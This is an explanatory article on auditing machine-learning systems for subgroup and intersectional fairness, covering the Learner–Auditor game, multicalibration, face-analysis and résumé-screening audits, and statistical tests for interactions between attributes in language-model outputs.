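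The equivalence theorem covers the case where the overall rate is exactly one half, so that both lemmas apply. Learning theorists call the prediction task *weak agnostic learning*. The learner must find a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in the class beats chance by a given margin, without assuming that some rule fits the data perfectly. The theorem shows that an algorithm for this task can be used to audit for subgroup fairness, and that an auditing algorithm can be used for the task, with some loss of precision in each direction.

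Plain accuracy is a poor guide when the overall rate is far from one half. If a lender approves 5 percent of applicants, guessing "rejected" for everyone is right 95 percent of the time but identifies no subgroup. The practical version of the audit therefore gives each person a score, which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the overall rate, and looks for the subgroup with the highest or lowest total. In the first example, the unmarried women's total is 240 × 0.5 − 560 × 0.5 = −160, which means they received 160 fewer approvals than the overall rate would give. An auditor can fit a regression that predicts the scores from the protected attributes, then choose either everyone with a predicted score above zero or everyone with one below zero as the subgroup.

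Kearns and colleagues call the resulting subgroup a certificate of unfairness. Anyone with the data can verify it by counting, regardless of how the auditor found it. An unsuccessful search does not certify fairness, because a better search might have found an unfair subgroup.

### How hard the search can be

The equivalence also lets Kearns and colleagues apply negative results from learning theory to auditing. Under standard assumptions, there are populations for which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This holds even when subgroups are defined by conjunctions, such as "female and over 60 and married". It also holds for linear threshold rules, which compute a weighted sum of a person's attributes and include everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff.

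The hardness result concerns worst cases with many attributes. An auditor with only ten two-valued attributes can check every group. For larger problems, the equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so a standard learning method that predicts the decisions well on one dataset can also audit that dataset. Such methods often succeed at tasks that are intractable in the worst case. Still, because of the hardness result, an auditor with many attributes cannot count on a fast method that never misses an unfair subgroup.

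Finding an unfair subgroup can be hard even in a simple population. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) considers attributes that follow independent bell curves, and linear rules that each split the population exactly in half. It extends a 2024 result by Hsu and colleagues to this simpler setting. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, the cryptographic problem of detecting a secret pattern in noisy equations, is hard. Under that assumption, once there are enough attributes, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to find a subgroup with even a hundredth of the largest weighted gap. In the hard cases, the decisions alternate in bands along a secret direction in the data. Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such bands, but in principle a developer who wanted to conceal discrimination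 could build them in.

### The Learner and the Auditor

Finding an unfair subgroup doesn't fix the classifier, and retraining it to treat that subgroup better may harm another. Kearns and colleagues therefore frame training as a game between two programs. The *Learner* proposes classifiers with low error, while the *Auditor* looks for subgroups and imposes penalties for unfairness. For a fraud filter, for example, the goal might be similar false positive rates in every subgroup.

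The Learner begins without penalties, so it returns the most accurate filter it can find. Suppose the Auditor finds that this filter flags too many honest customers over 60. The penalty then makes a false alarm about a customer over 60 count more than before in the Learner's next problem, and a false alarm about a younger customer count less. If the filter had flagged too few honest customers over 60, the penalty would have had the opposite effect, because the constraint limits gaps in both directions.

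In every later round, the Learner receives the training data, with all the attributes, and the average of the penalties so far. It returns the filter with the lowest total cost. The Auditor receives the protected attributes, the true outcomes and the decisions of all the earlier filters, mixed in equal proportions. It runs the search described above and returns the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, and the gap's direction. If that gap is within γ, the Auditor imposes no new penalty.

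The game runs for a fixed number of rounds, set in advance. Its output is the mixture of filters, which picks one at random for each new case, so two identical customers can receive different decisions. The fairness property applies to the mixture as a whole. Ideally the game ends near an equilibrium, where the Learner cannot lower its total loss and the Auditor cannot find a worse violation. Some solution always exists, because a filter that makes the same decision about everyone treats all subgroups equally, but that filter is useless for catching fraud.

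Kearns and colleagues prove that, within a polynomial number of rounds, one version of the game comes close to the lowest error the fairness constraint allows. This version adds random noise to the Learner's costs and assumes that both programs solve their own problems perfectly. The bound is not very practical, since the formula gives about 100 million rounds for 2,000 cases, an accuracy parameter of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. Their experiments use a simpler version called *fictitious play*, in which each program responds to the other's average behavior so far. Fictitious play is certain to converge only in the limit, and the experiments replace the perfect programs with linear regressions, so the proofs don't apply directly.

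### What happened on four datasets

The game is worth its trouble only if ordinary single-attribute training leaves subgroups badly treated. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested this on four datasets, using false positive rates and subgroups formed by linear threshold rules:

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error if the guess is always the commoner outcome |
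|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18, related to race | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4: race, income, age, gender | 49% |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5, including age, gender, relationships and alcohol use | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3: age, race, gender | 50% |

Each case in Communities and Crime is an American community, with protected attributes such as the percentage of Black residents. The researchers reduced the much larger original Law School and Adult datasets to balance the two outcomes.

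For comparison, they trained models with a version of an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, which equalizes false positive rates only across groups based on single attributes. They then searched those models for unfair subgroups. The models did well on single attributes, but on three of the four datasets they had much larger subgroup gaps than the game's models. On the fourth, Law School, single-attribute training produced nearly the same subgroup fairness as the game. Law School's small number of protected attributes can't be the whole explanation, because Adult has even fewer and showed a large difference.

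Training to reduce the gaps on single attributes also reduced the subgroup gaps on every dataset except Student, though by less than the game did. This fits Molina and Loiseau's finding that much of the disparity between cells in census data comes from single-attribute gaps adding up.

The loss in accuracy varied. On Communities and Crime, the game cut the largest weighted gap it found from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12 to 16 percent. The excess or shortfall of false positives in the worst subgroup fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10, and total errors rose from about 240 to 320. In the first experiment on the same data, removing the gap entirely raised the error rate to about 21 percent. On Student, the game eliminated the gap and added about 2 percentage points of error. Single-attribute training never got the gap below 0.002 and added more than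 3 points. But a weighted gap of 0.002 among 396 students amounts to less than one student, so that comparison is weak evidence.

The game converged within thousands of rounds on the Communities and Crime and Law School datasets. On Adult, the error rate was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. Even so, some of the models the game produced along the way were useful compromises between error and fairness.

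All these gaps are lower limits, since the Auditor's regression could have missed a worse subgroup. To check, Kearns and colleagues reran the Communities and Crime experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested a grid of about 400 subgroups directly. The first classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in largely white communities. The bias had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the largest weighted gap in the grid had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. This is good evidence that the Auditor works with two attributes, but little evidence of how well it searches over 18.

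A more serious limitation is that Kearns and colleagues measured every result on the training data. With 18 attributes and fewer than 2,000 cases, the Auditor may flag gaps that arose by chance in the sample, and the Learner may remove gaps only for the communities in that data. The researchers measured how well the game works as an optimizer and left tests on new cases to later work. The comparison with single-attribute training is therefore stronger evidence that subgroup gaps can survive in a fitted model than that the game will remove them in use.

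### Newer ways to search

Several recent methods focus on auditing a finished model and separating real disparities from chance. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique psychologists use to check whether a test works the same way for different people. It builds a tree of subgroups and handles attributes such as age without first cutting them into bands. Kearns and colleagues had to split such attributes at their averages for the single-attribute training. *FairTree* also separates systematic bias in a subgroup's predictions from greater variability, which may call for a different remedy.

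*KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, shuffles the group labels 5,000 times to see how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance, then corrects for the number of comparisons. It flags groups below a minimum size as too small to test, and the paper warns against reading an inconclusive result as evidence of fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses statistical tests to flag individual subgroups, and lets the auditor test both whether a disparity exists and whether it exceeds a chosen tolerance.

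An auditor who can query the model directly doesn't have to rely on cases already on file. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies how an auditor can estimate disparities by choosing queries from a pool of unlabeled cases. Its measure keeps the sign of each disparity, so it shows whether a group fares better or worse than others.

The auditor has to search again after a repair, as the reversals in Communities and Crime illustrate. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, repeats the audit with the original subgroup definitions to check whether the worst-treated group now fares better and whether new disparities have appeared. It also adds the picture's visual context as a dimension, so its subgroups can combine a person's attributes with the circumstances of the photograph.

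### Which groups count

An algorithm can search only the class of groups it is given. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that this leaves researchers with a dilemma. If they seek equal rates across all possible subgroups, they must keep dividing people until each group contains one person. If they stop earlier, they must choose which groups to protect, and any choice can repeat the fairness gerrymandering they set out to prevent.

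Kong imagines a hiring algorithm that favors Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men with U.S. citizenship and West Coast degrees. Should the second group also be protected, or is its low success rate a coincidence? A list of legally protected traits would answer this, but it would leave out traits the law has not yet recognized. Sexual orientation was missing from these lists until fairly recently.

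Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that are simple to describe and large enough to measure. Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the very discrimination at issue. This limit still differs from that of an audit covering only race, because more data can make a small group measurable but can't extend the audit to sex. Until somebody collects that data, though, the effect on people in the missing group is the same, which is a good reason to list untested groups in the guarantee. The endless division into smaller groups is also less troubling if auditors keep checking whether other attributes matter without claiming to have covered every group.

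Some people don't appear in any of the categories. Kong cites the designer and scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and describes airport scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female". Either choice can trigger an alarm, because the scanner compares the traveler's body with a standard for the selected sex. Even an exhaustive audit of false alarms by race and recorded sex would have no cell for nonbinary travelers. Existing categories can cause problems too. Buyl and De Bie point out that disability covers very different conditions, and that people may report their ethnicity differently at different times and places.

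The requirement that similar people receive similar scores doesn't mention groups, but *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows that a system can meet it and still discriminate. Suppose a fair system scores job applicants, and most members of one ethnic group score between 60 and 70. An employer leaves scores below 60 alone, reverses the order of those from 60 to 70 by subtracting each from 120, and takes 20 points off every score above 70. An applicant with 68 now gets 52, one with 62 gets 58, and one with 80 gets 60. No two scores are further apart than before, so similar people still receive similar scores. Yet the best applicants in the targeted group now rank below its weaker ones, and below outsiders who originally scored 55. Räz notes that group checks would catch some of these manipulations, which suggests using the two approaches together.

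Kong's broader complaint is that equal rates across cells capture neither intersectionality nor fairness. Intersectionality, in this view, concerns how systems such as racism and sexism work together, and finer categories don't explain that. A subgroup audit can report that a face recognition system fails on Black women, but the causes may include who collected the training photographs, under what working conditions, and who was in a position to notice the gap. This is a strong objection to calling a system "intersectionally fair" just because its rates match. It has less force against a guarantee only that certain rates are close, and an audit that finds a disparity gives investigators a reason to look into its causes.

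Equal rates may even preserve an injustice. Kong describes a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women, that receives applications from 30 white men and 3 Black women. Admitting a third of each group would bring in 10 white men and 1 Black woman and leave the imbalance as it was, so Kong argues that fairness may require a higher rate for the Black women. Suppose the program admits 2 of them and 9 of the white men. The Black women's admission rate is then 67 percent, against 33 percent overall. Multiplying the difference by their share of the applicants, one eleventh, gives a weighted gap of about 0.03, so an audit with a tolerance of 0.02 would report a violation. An auditor who accepts Kong's argument could still use the same search, but would have to score each decision against a target rate for the applicant's group instead of the overall rate.

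## What intersectional audits of AI systems have found

The best-known intersectional audit of an AI system compared only four groups, so it needed no search algorithm. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men, 7.1 percent of lighter-skinned women, 12.0 percent of darker-skinned men and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

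Compared with lighter-skinned men, being a woman adds 6.8 points to the error rate and having darker skin adds 11.7. Addition alone would therefore predict an error rate of 18.8 percent for darker-skinned women, and the true rate is 15.9 points higher. (The earlier formula for interaction starts from the overall average instead of from one group. With four groups of equal size it gives a quarter of this figure, but both versions are zero in the same cases.)

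A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies from the first audit had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the test, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of them.

### Changing one word or two

An auditor can test a language model for bias by changing the identity words in a text and checking whether the model's answer changes. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, HInter, that automates this. The tool takes an existing text and replaces either one word connected with race, gender or body, or two words connected with different attributes. It then discards any new version whose grammatical structure differs from the original's, which eliminated 97.6 percent of about 132 million candidates. It gives the model the original and each remaining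 version. If the answers differ, HInter counts the test as exposing bias, on the grounds that the replaced words should not matter to the task.

In one test, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The review mentions a special heaven for "people" who make the world laugh, and says "British" moviegoers should recognize one of the actors. GPT-3.5 classified it as negative, and still did when HInter changed only "British" to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women". When HInter made both changes, GPT-3.5 classified the review as positive. Souani and colleagues call such a failure hidden, because neither single-word test reveals it.

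The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several relatives of BERT, an older language model, on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. Of the tests that changed two words at once, 14.61 percent exposed bias. Of those failures, 16.62 percent were hidden, meaning that neither change exposed bias on its own, which amounts to about 2.4 percent of all two-word tests. Testing only pairs would not be enough either, because the two-word tests missed 11,705 of the 70,630 single-word changes that altered an answer, or about 17 percent.

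The failure rate depends heavily on the task. GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 7 percent of the two-word tests on film reviews, but in 91 percent of those on European Union laws, where it had to choose several topics from a list of 100. Any change in the chosen topics counted as bias, so some of that 91 percent probably reflects unstable answers more than a reaction to identity. Some replacements also change the meaning of the text. In another film review, HInter turned praise for a "cute" cartoon into praise for a "manly" one.

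Even a real hidden failure may come from effects that add rather than interact. Two small shifts can together cross a cutoff that neither crosses alone, as with the applicants who lost 10 points for each trait and needed 85 to pass. When Rahul and colleagues applied HInter's rule to simulated answers with additive effects, it flagged nearly every question. They conclude that the rule is weak evidence of interaction, though HInter remains useful for finding inputs that fail.

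### Questions about two people

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a Black man and then a white woman approach someone sitting under a tree, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. A short version contains no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A longer version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy marijuana.

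*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on 5,232 questions about people who differ in race and gender, and 2,880 about people who differ in race and socioeconomic status. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and a small version of Llama 3, all older than today's leading models. When a question gave no clue to the answer, five of the models declined to guess on at least 99 percent of the race and gender questions, and on 82 to 91 percent of the race and status questions. Llama 3 declined on only 24 percent of the race and gender questions and 46 percent of the race and status questions.

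Stereotypes mattered more when the text contained the answer. On race and status, the models were right 72 to 80 percent of the time when the correct answer matched a stereotype, and 58 to 67 percent of the time when it contradicted one. A model can thus decline to guess when the text lacks the answer and still make more mistakes when the correct answer contradicts a stereotype.

On race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for five of the six models, but this result is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 92 percent of these questions correctly, and its bias score of 0.99 means that 99.5 percent of its definite answers matched a stereotype. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the correct answers match a stereotype, which leaves very few questions whose correct answer contradicts one. For each of the six models, the published accuracy on those few questions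 is also identical to the bias score, which looks like a copying error.

Whether a model appeared fair also depended on the measure used. On race and status, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a size-weighted subgroup gap of only 0.02, but its differential fairness value was 1.11, which means one group was about three times as likely as another to receive a favorable answer.

### Résumé screening

According to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells hiring software to most large American companies, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Each of those groups is defined by one dimension. A large experiment on language models suggests how much checking each group separately could miss.

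An and colleagues describe the experiment in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés, assigned work experience, education and skills at random, and chose names that signal race and gender. Five models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores, relative to those of white men, were as follows (the averages for both sexes and both races assume groups of equal size):

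| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| Both races | −0.15 | +0.30 | |

A check on race alone finds a gap of 0.07 points. That gap combines a penalty of 0.30 points for Black men, compared with white men, and an advantage of 0.16 points for Black women, compared with white women. If the effects of race and gender simply added, Black women would score 0.08 points below white men. They actually score 0.38 points above, so the interaction is 0.46 points. This is a milder form of the failure in the classifier that accepted only Black men and white women, and it occurred in a model that many people used.

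The differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cutoff. If employers advance candidates who score at least 80, as about 35 percent do, the bias raises the chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lowers it by 1.4 for Black men. All five models favored women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

Averaging over a broad group can also hide the penalty. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint from the same project, first compares white men with everyone who is female or Black. That broad group scores higher on average than white men, although the Black men in it score lower.

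Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released up to April 2026. They matched pairs of fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real job postings and asked each model for a yes-or-no decision on each candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women.

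Their candidates include all four combinations of race and gender, but they report race and gender separately. GPT-5.4-mini shows almost no gap by race or by gender, which is consistent with either equal treatment or a penalty for Black men offset by an advantage for Black women. The two studies also disagree about GPT-3.5 Turbo. It favored women when it scored résumés and men when it made yes-or-no decisions, so an audit result may not carry over to a different prompt.

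An earlier study, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), shows that the choice of names matters too. It used three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, and ran 27 tests of each comparison, one for each combination of model and occupation. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27. In the overall race comparison, white names did better in 85 percent of the tests, but they were also more common in ordinary text. With equally common names, Black names did better in 52 percent of the tests and white names in 22 percent.

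The study's gender results show that checking gender alone can even get the direction of bias wrong. Men's names did better overall in 52 percent of the tests and women's in 11 percent. Within each race, however, women's names did better more often than men's, in 67 percent of tests versus 15 percent among Black names and 26 percent versus 19 percent among white names. The reversal may arise because each test selected the top tenth of a different pool of résumés. Unequal group sizes can't explain it, since every group had the same number of names.

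Other audits have found little or no interaction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a test of six models with imaginary job seekers and job ads, some of which used subtly excluding language. For the ads with that language, Black women received an average of 6.80 out of 10 and Black men 6.78. Gender gaps within each race were at most 0.16 points, and there was no statistically significant interaction between race and gender. However, the test could have missed a small interaction because it had only 120 ratings per group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports an interaction between race and gender for a version of the Grok chatbot, but the result only just passes the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.048). An audit that runs dozens of tests will produce a few such results by chance.

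Pymetrics had measured bias in its hiring tool, which was already in use, by pooling applicants across all employers and positions rather than checking each job separately. According to Fortune (2026), a Stanford-led team analyzed 1,746 positions individually. In 10.62 percent of them, the tool recommended Black applicants at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most-recommended racial group. Black applicants submitted almost 40,000 applications to those positions, about a quarter of their total.

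### How 3 and 4 can make 5

Many audits report an interaction whenever a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone, even though the separate effects may only be adding up. Rahul and colleagues show that the same rule also misses real interactions.

Consider a model that estimates people's anxiety and depression from short descriptions. It rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man. If the two effects add, the model will rate a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man.

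An auditor can plot anxiety on one axis and depression on the other, then measure how far each person is from the Hindu man. Suppose the Hindu woman is 3 points away and the Muslim man is 4. If those two shifts are at right angles and simply add, the Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points away. The rule flags her because she is farther away than either of them, even though neither attribute has changed the effect of the other.

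Rahul and colleagues prove that this is the normal result. When two shifts are equally large and simply add, the rule flags the combination unless the angle between them is at least 120 degrees.

When two shifts go in opposite directions, the rule can make the reverse mistake and miss a real interaction. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 4 points and being Muslim lowers it by 3. Adding the shifts gives a rating 1 point above the reference for a Muslim woman. If the model rates her 3 points above the reference, the interaction is 2 points. The rule misses it because 3 is less than the 4-point shift for being a woman.

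### Starting from the sum

The researchers' alternative measures how far each combination is from the sum of its parts. They predict each person's ratings with a regression that includes all the attributes but no terms for combinations. They then average the residuals (actual minus predicted ratings) of everyone in a cell, and the size of that average is the cell's score. The Muslim woman in the first example scores zero.

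Chance alone will move most scores in a real sample away from zero. To find out how far, the researchers run this test:

1. Keep everyone's predicted ratings, but flip the sign of each person's residual at random. An interaction pushes the residuals in a cell in the same direction, so the flips cancel it. The separate effects of the attributes remain.
2. Refit the regression and calculate the scores again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
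3. Adjust the scores for cell size, because small cells vary more, and record the highest score in each artificial dataset.
4. Flag a real cell only if its score exceeds 95 percent of those highest scores. This should keep the chance of even one false flag across the whole audit near 5 percent.

Earlier audits often shuffle the identity labels among people instead. Shuffling removes the separate effects of each identity as well as their interaction, so it tests only whether identity matters at all. A cell can easily show a significant result because two separate biases add together, even if there is no interaction.

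To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from language models' real answers, keeping the separate effects and removing every interaction. Each dataset had 738 pairs of attribute values to test. They then planted interactions of known size and counted how many each method found:

| What the score measures | Comparison data | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
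|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average, compared with each attribute alone | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Distance from the average, compared with each attribute alone | Flipped residuals | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum | Flipped residuals | 0.09 | 84% |

Flipping the residuals fixes the false flags even under the old rule, but it doesn't fix the missed interactions, which come from measuring the wrong distance. For a fairly small interaction in the same direction as the combined shift, the old rule did slightly better, detecting 43 percent compared with the new method's 38 percent. For one at a right angle to that shift, the old rule detected none and the new method detected 53 percent.

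The researchers acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favored their new method, because the planted pattern copied cells the method had flagged in real answers and so was a kind of interaction it detects well. When an interaction affected only one question, the new method found 53 percent of cases. Running a separate regression for each question found 97 percent, but about half of the regressions' flags were false.

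When a questionnaire asks for whole-number answers, rounding works like a cutoff, so two effects that add in a model's underlying rating can interact in the rounded answer. On rounded data, the new method raised a false flag in 20 percent of datasets, or 40 percent if interactions caused by rounding also count as false. A single flagged cell in a questionnaire audit is therefore weak evidence.

### Thirteen models and 10,000 imaginary people

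Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. They placed each person in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as waiting for a ferry. Thirteen open models answered 82 questions about each person, including whether the person is "the life of the party". The researchers combined the answers into nine scores for traits such as extraversion and anxiety.

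The old rule, with shuffled labels, flagged 7.1 percent of the 738 pairs on average, or about 52 per model. The new method flagged 3.0 percent, or 22. Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists, so the old rule wasn't just a more lenient version of the new one. The new method's share rose to 7.5 percent when the researchers analyzed the individual questions instead of the nine scores that summarize the answers.

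Pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2 percent of the pairs tested but a third of the flags. The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than their two labels predicted. The differences were small, at 0.28 points for a typical model on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21.

To check the cause, the researchers took the same fictional person and changed only two labels, first separately and then together. This confirmed the interaction between "transgender person" and "queer" in all 13 models. It also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them, when the labels changed from Brahmin to Dalit, a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and from rich to poor working class. The main audit had too little data to find this interaction because the researchers had excluded 47 pairs of caste and class with fewer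 than 50 people each. Its lack of flags for caste was therefore not evidence that caste and class didn't interact.

Only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again in a new sample of 5,000 people. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the strongest pairs still interacted in most models, but the lower anxiety of queer transgender people weakened or disappeared in most of them. An auditor who used only one wording could therefore find a real interaction but misjudge whom it favors.

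The use of fictional people also limits the conclusions. The researchers assigned most attributes independently, so the sample doesn't resemble India's population and includes contradictions, such as a man described as lesbian. The audit covers one country and only pairs of attributes. It measures the personalities and symptoms that models attribute to people, not outcomes such as hiring. These limits affect the 3.0 percent figure more than the criticism of the old rule, because that criticism rests on a proof and on data with known answers.

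### Why the distinction matters for repairs

People with a combination of attributes can suffer serious harm even when the attributes don't interact, as the older women at the bank did. An interaction can also reduce a disadvantage, as when the models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the separate effects of the two labels predicted. An audit therefore has to report both how people with each combination fare and whether the attributes interact.

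Harms that add up across attributes need a different fix from harms caused by an interaction between attributes. If a screening program deducts 3 points from women and 4 from Muslims, a Muslim woman loses 7. Removing both deductions removes the whole loss, so the developer can work on one attribute at a time.

That approach would fail for GPT-3.5 Turbo's résumé scores. Suppose an employer adjusted them until men and women had the same average, and Black and white candidates did too. The scores would pass a check on race or gender alone, but Black men and white women would still score 0.23 points lower than white men and Black women. To remove that gap, the employer would have to adjust the scores for combinations of race and gender, or the developer would have to train the model to treat the combinations equally.

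## Multicalibration: predictions that hold within every subgroup

Many systems output a probability instead of a decision, such as a bank's model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Such a model is calibrated if its predictions match how often applicants repay. It can be calibrated among men, among women and in every age band, and still give older women predictions that are much too low. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, a stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within every subgroup in a given class.

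### The definition

Suppose each person has a true probability of the outcome, given everything the model can observe about them. Nobody sees these probabilities, only whether each person repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state their conditions with a tolerance α:

- A model is *accurate in expectation* on a group if its average prediction there is within α of the group's average true probability.
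- It is *calibrated* on a group if, for each value it predicts, the members who receive that value have an average true probability within α of it. The model may break this rule for up to a fraction α of the group, because some values go to too few people to check.
- It is *multiaccurate* if it is accurate in expectation on every group in the class.
- It is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated on every group in the class.

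Their learning method also requires every group to contain at least a share γ of the population.

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because errors at different scores can cancel. Suppose every member of a group has a 50 percent chance of repaying, and the model predicts 100 percent for half of them and 0 percent for the rest. The average prediction is right, but every prediction is off by 50 percentage points. A calibration check detects these errors because it compares predictions with outcomes at each score separately.

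Predictions can be calibrated on a broad group but wrong for smaller groups within it. A bank could assign everyone in a poor neighborhood the neighborhood's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated for the neighborhood, but the bank would turn away the residents who are likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if its class of groups includes one that identifies those residents. The groups in Kearns and colleagues' audits are defined only by protected attributes, but multicalibration can use groups defined by anything in the data, for example by a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

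### Correcting a constant prediction

Imagine a bank with 1,000 applicants in each of four cells. Their true repayment rates follow a milder version of the pattern in the classifier that accepted only Black men and white women:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Countryside | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that predicts 50 percent for everyone is perfectly calibrated among city, country, salaried and self-employed applicants, but it is off by 30 points for every combination of location and employment type, such as salaried city applicants.

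The correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts from this prediction. It looks for a group in the class, and a score within that group, where the predictions are wrong by more than the tolerance. It shifts those people's predictions by the size of the error and searches again. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and the class contains the four single-attribute groups and one combination, salaried city applicants.

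1. Salaried city applicants have a score of 50 percent, but 80 percent of them repay. The algorithm raises their predictions to 80 percent.
2. The city applicants who still have a score of 50 percent are now all self-employed, and 20 percent of them repay. Their predictions drop to 20 percent.
3. The salaried applicants who still have a score of 50 percent all live in the countryside, and 20 percent of them repay. Their predictions drop to 20 percent too.
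4. The country applicants who still have a score of 50 percent are all self-employed, and 80 percent of them repay. Their predictions rise to 80 percent.

Every prediction now matches the true rate. Including one combination in the class was enough to reveal the errors in the other three, because the first correction gave salaried city applicants a different score from everyone else.

### Why the corrections end

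Groups overlap, so a correction for one group can spoil the predictions for another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use squared error to prove that the corrections eventually end.

Take the people whose predictions the algorithm is about to shift, and let δ be their average error (true probability minus prediction). For a person with true probability *p* and prediction *x*, the shift changes the squared error from (*p* − *x*)² to (*p* − *x* − δ)², which is a reduction of 2δ(*p* − *x*) − δ². The average of *p* − *x* among these people is δ, so the average reduction is 2δ² − δ² = δ². If they make up a share β of the population, the squared error of the whole population falls by

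β × δ²

At the bank, each correction removes an error of 0.3 for a quarter of the applicants, so it lowers the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. The mean squared error starts at 0.09 and falls to 0.0675, 0.045, 0.0225 and then zero.

The algorithm can never return to an earlier set of predictions, because their squared error was higher. It also cannot continue indefinitely, because squared error cannot fall below zero. A constant prediction of one half has a squared error of at most ¼. If each step corrects an error larger than α for at least a share β of the population, the algorithm can make at most 1/(4βα²) corrections. For the bank, that limit is 400, though the algorithm needed only four.

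In general, the algorithm sorts scores into bands about α wide and skips any band that holds less than α² of a group. Since each group contains at least a share γ of the population, β is at least α²γ, and the number of corrections is at most on the order of 1/(α⁴γ). The finished model consists of the starting prediction and a list of corrections, so this bound also limits its size. If a circuit of size *s* can test membership in any group, the model needs a circuit of size at most on the order of *s*/(α⁴γ), however many groups the class contains.

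The algorithm can also start from an existing model. Since each correction lowers squared error, multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy in the way that equal false positive rates can. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated model comes within 6α of the lowest squared error in any chosen set of models. This bound is weak, because with α at 0.05 it permits an extra 0.3, while always predicting one half gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The fact that each correction lowers squared error is more informative, but it assumes that the algorithm can measure each group's error well enough from a sample.

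### The reach of the group class

If the bank removes salaried city applicants from its class of groups, leaving only the four single-attribute groups, the algorithm stops before its first correction, because 50 percent is the right average for each of them. The model is multicalibrated on that class, but its predictions are still off by 30 points in every cell, and more data wouldn't change this.

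At the other extreme, if every person were a separate group, calibration would require each individual's true probability, which can't be estimated from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take a middle course and require calibration on every sufficiently large group that a computation of limited size can identify. They reason that a learner should find whatever an auditor could have found efficiently in the same data.

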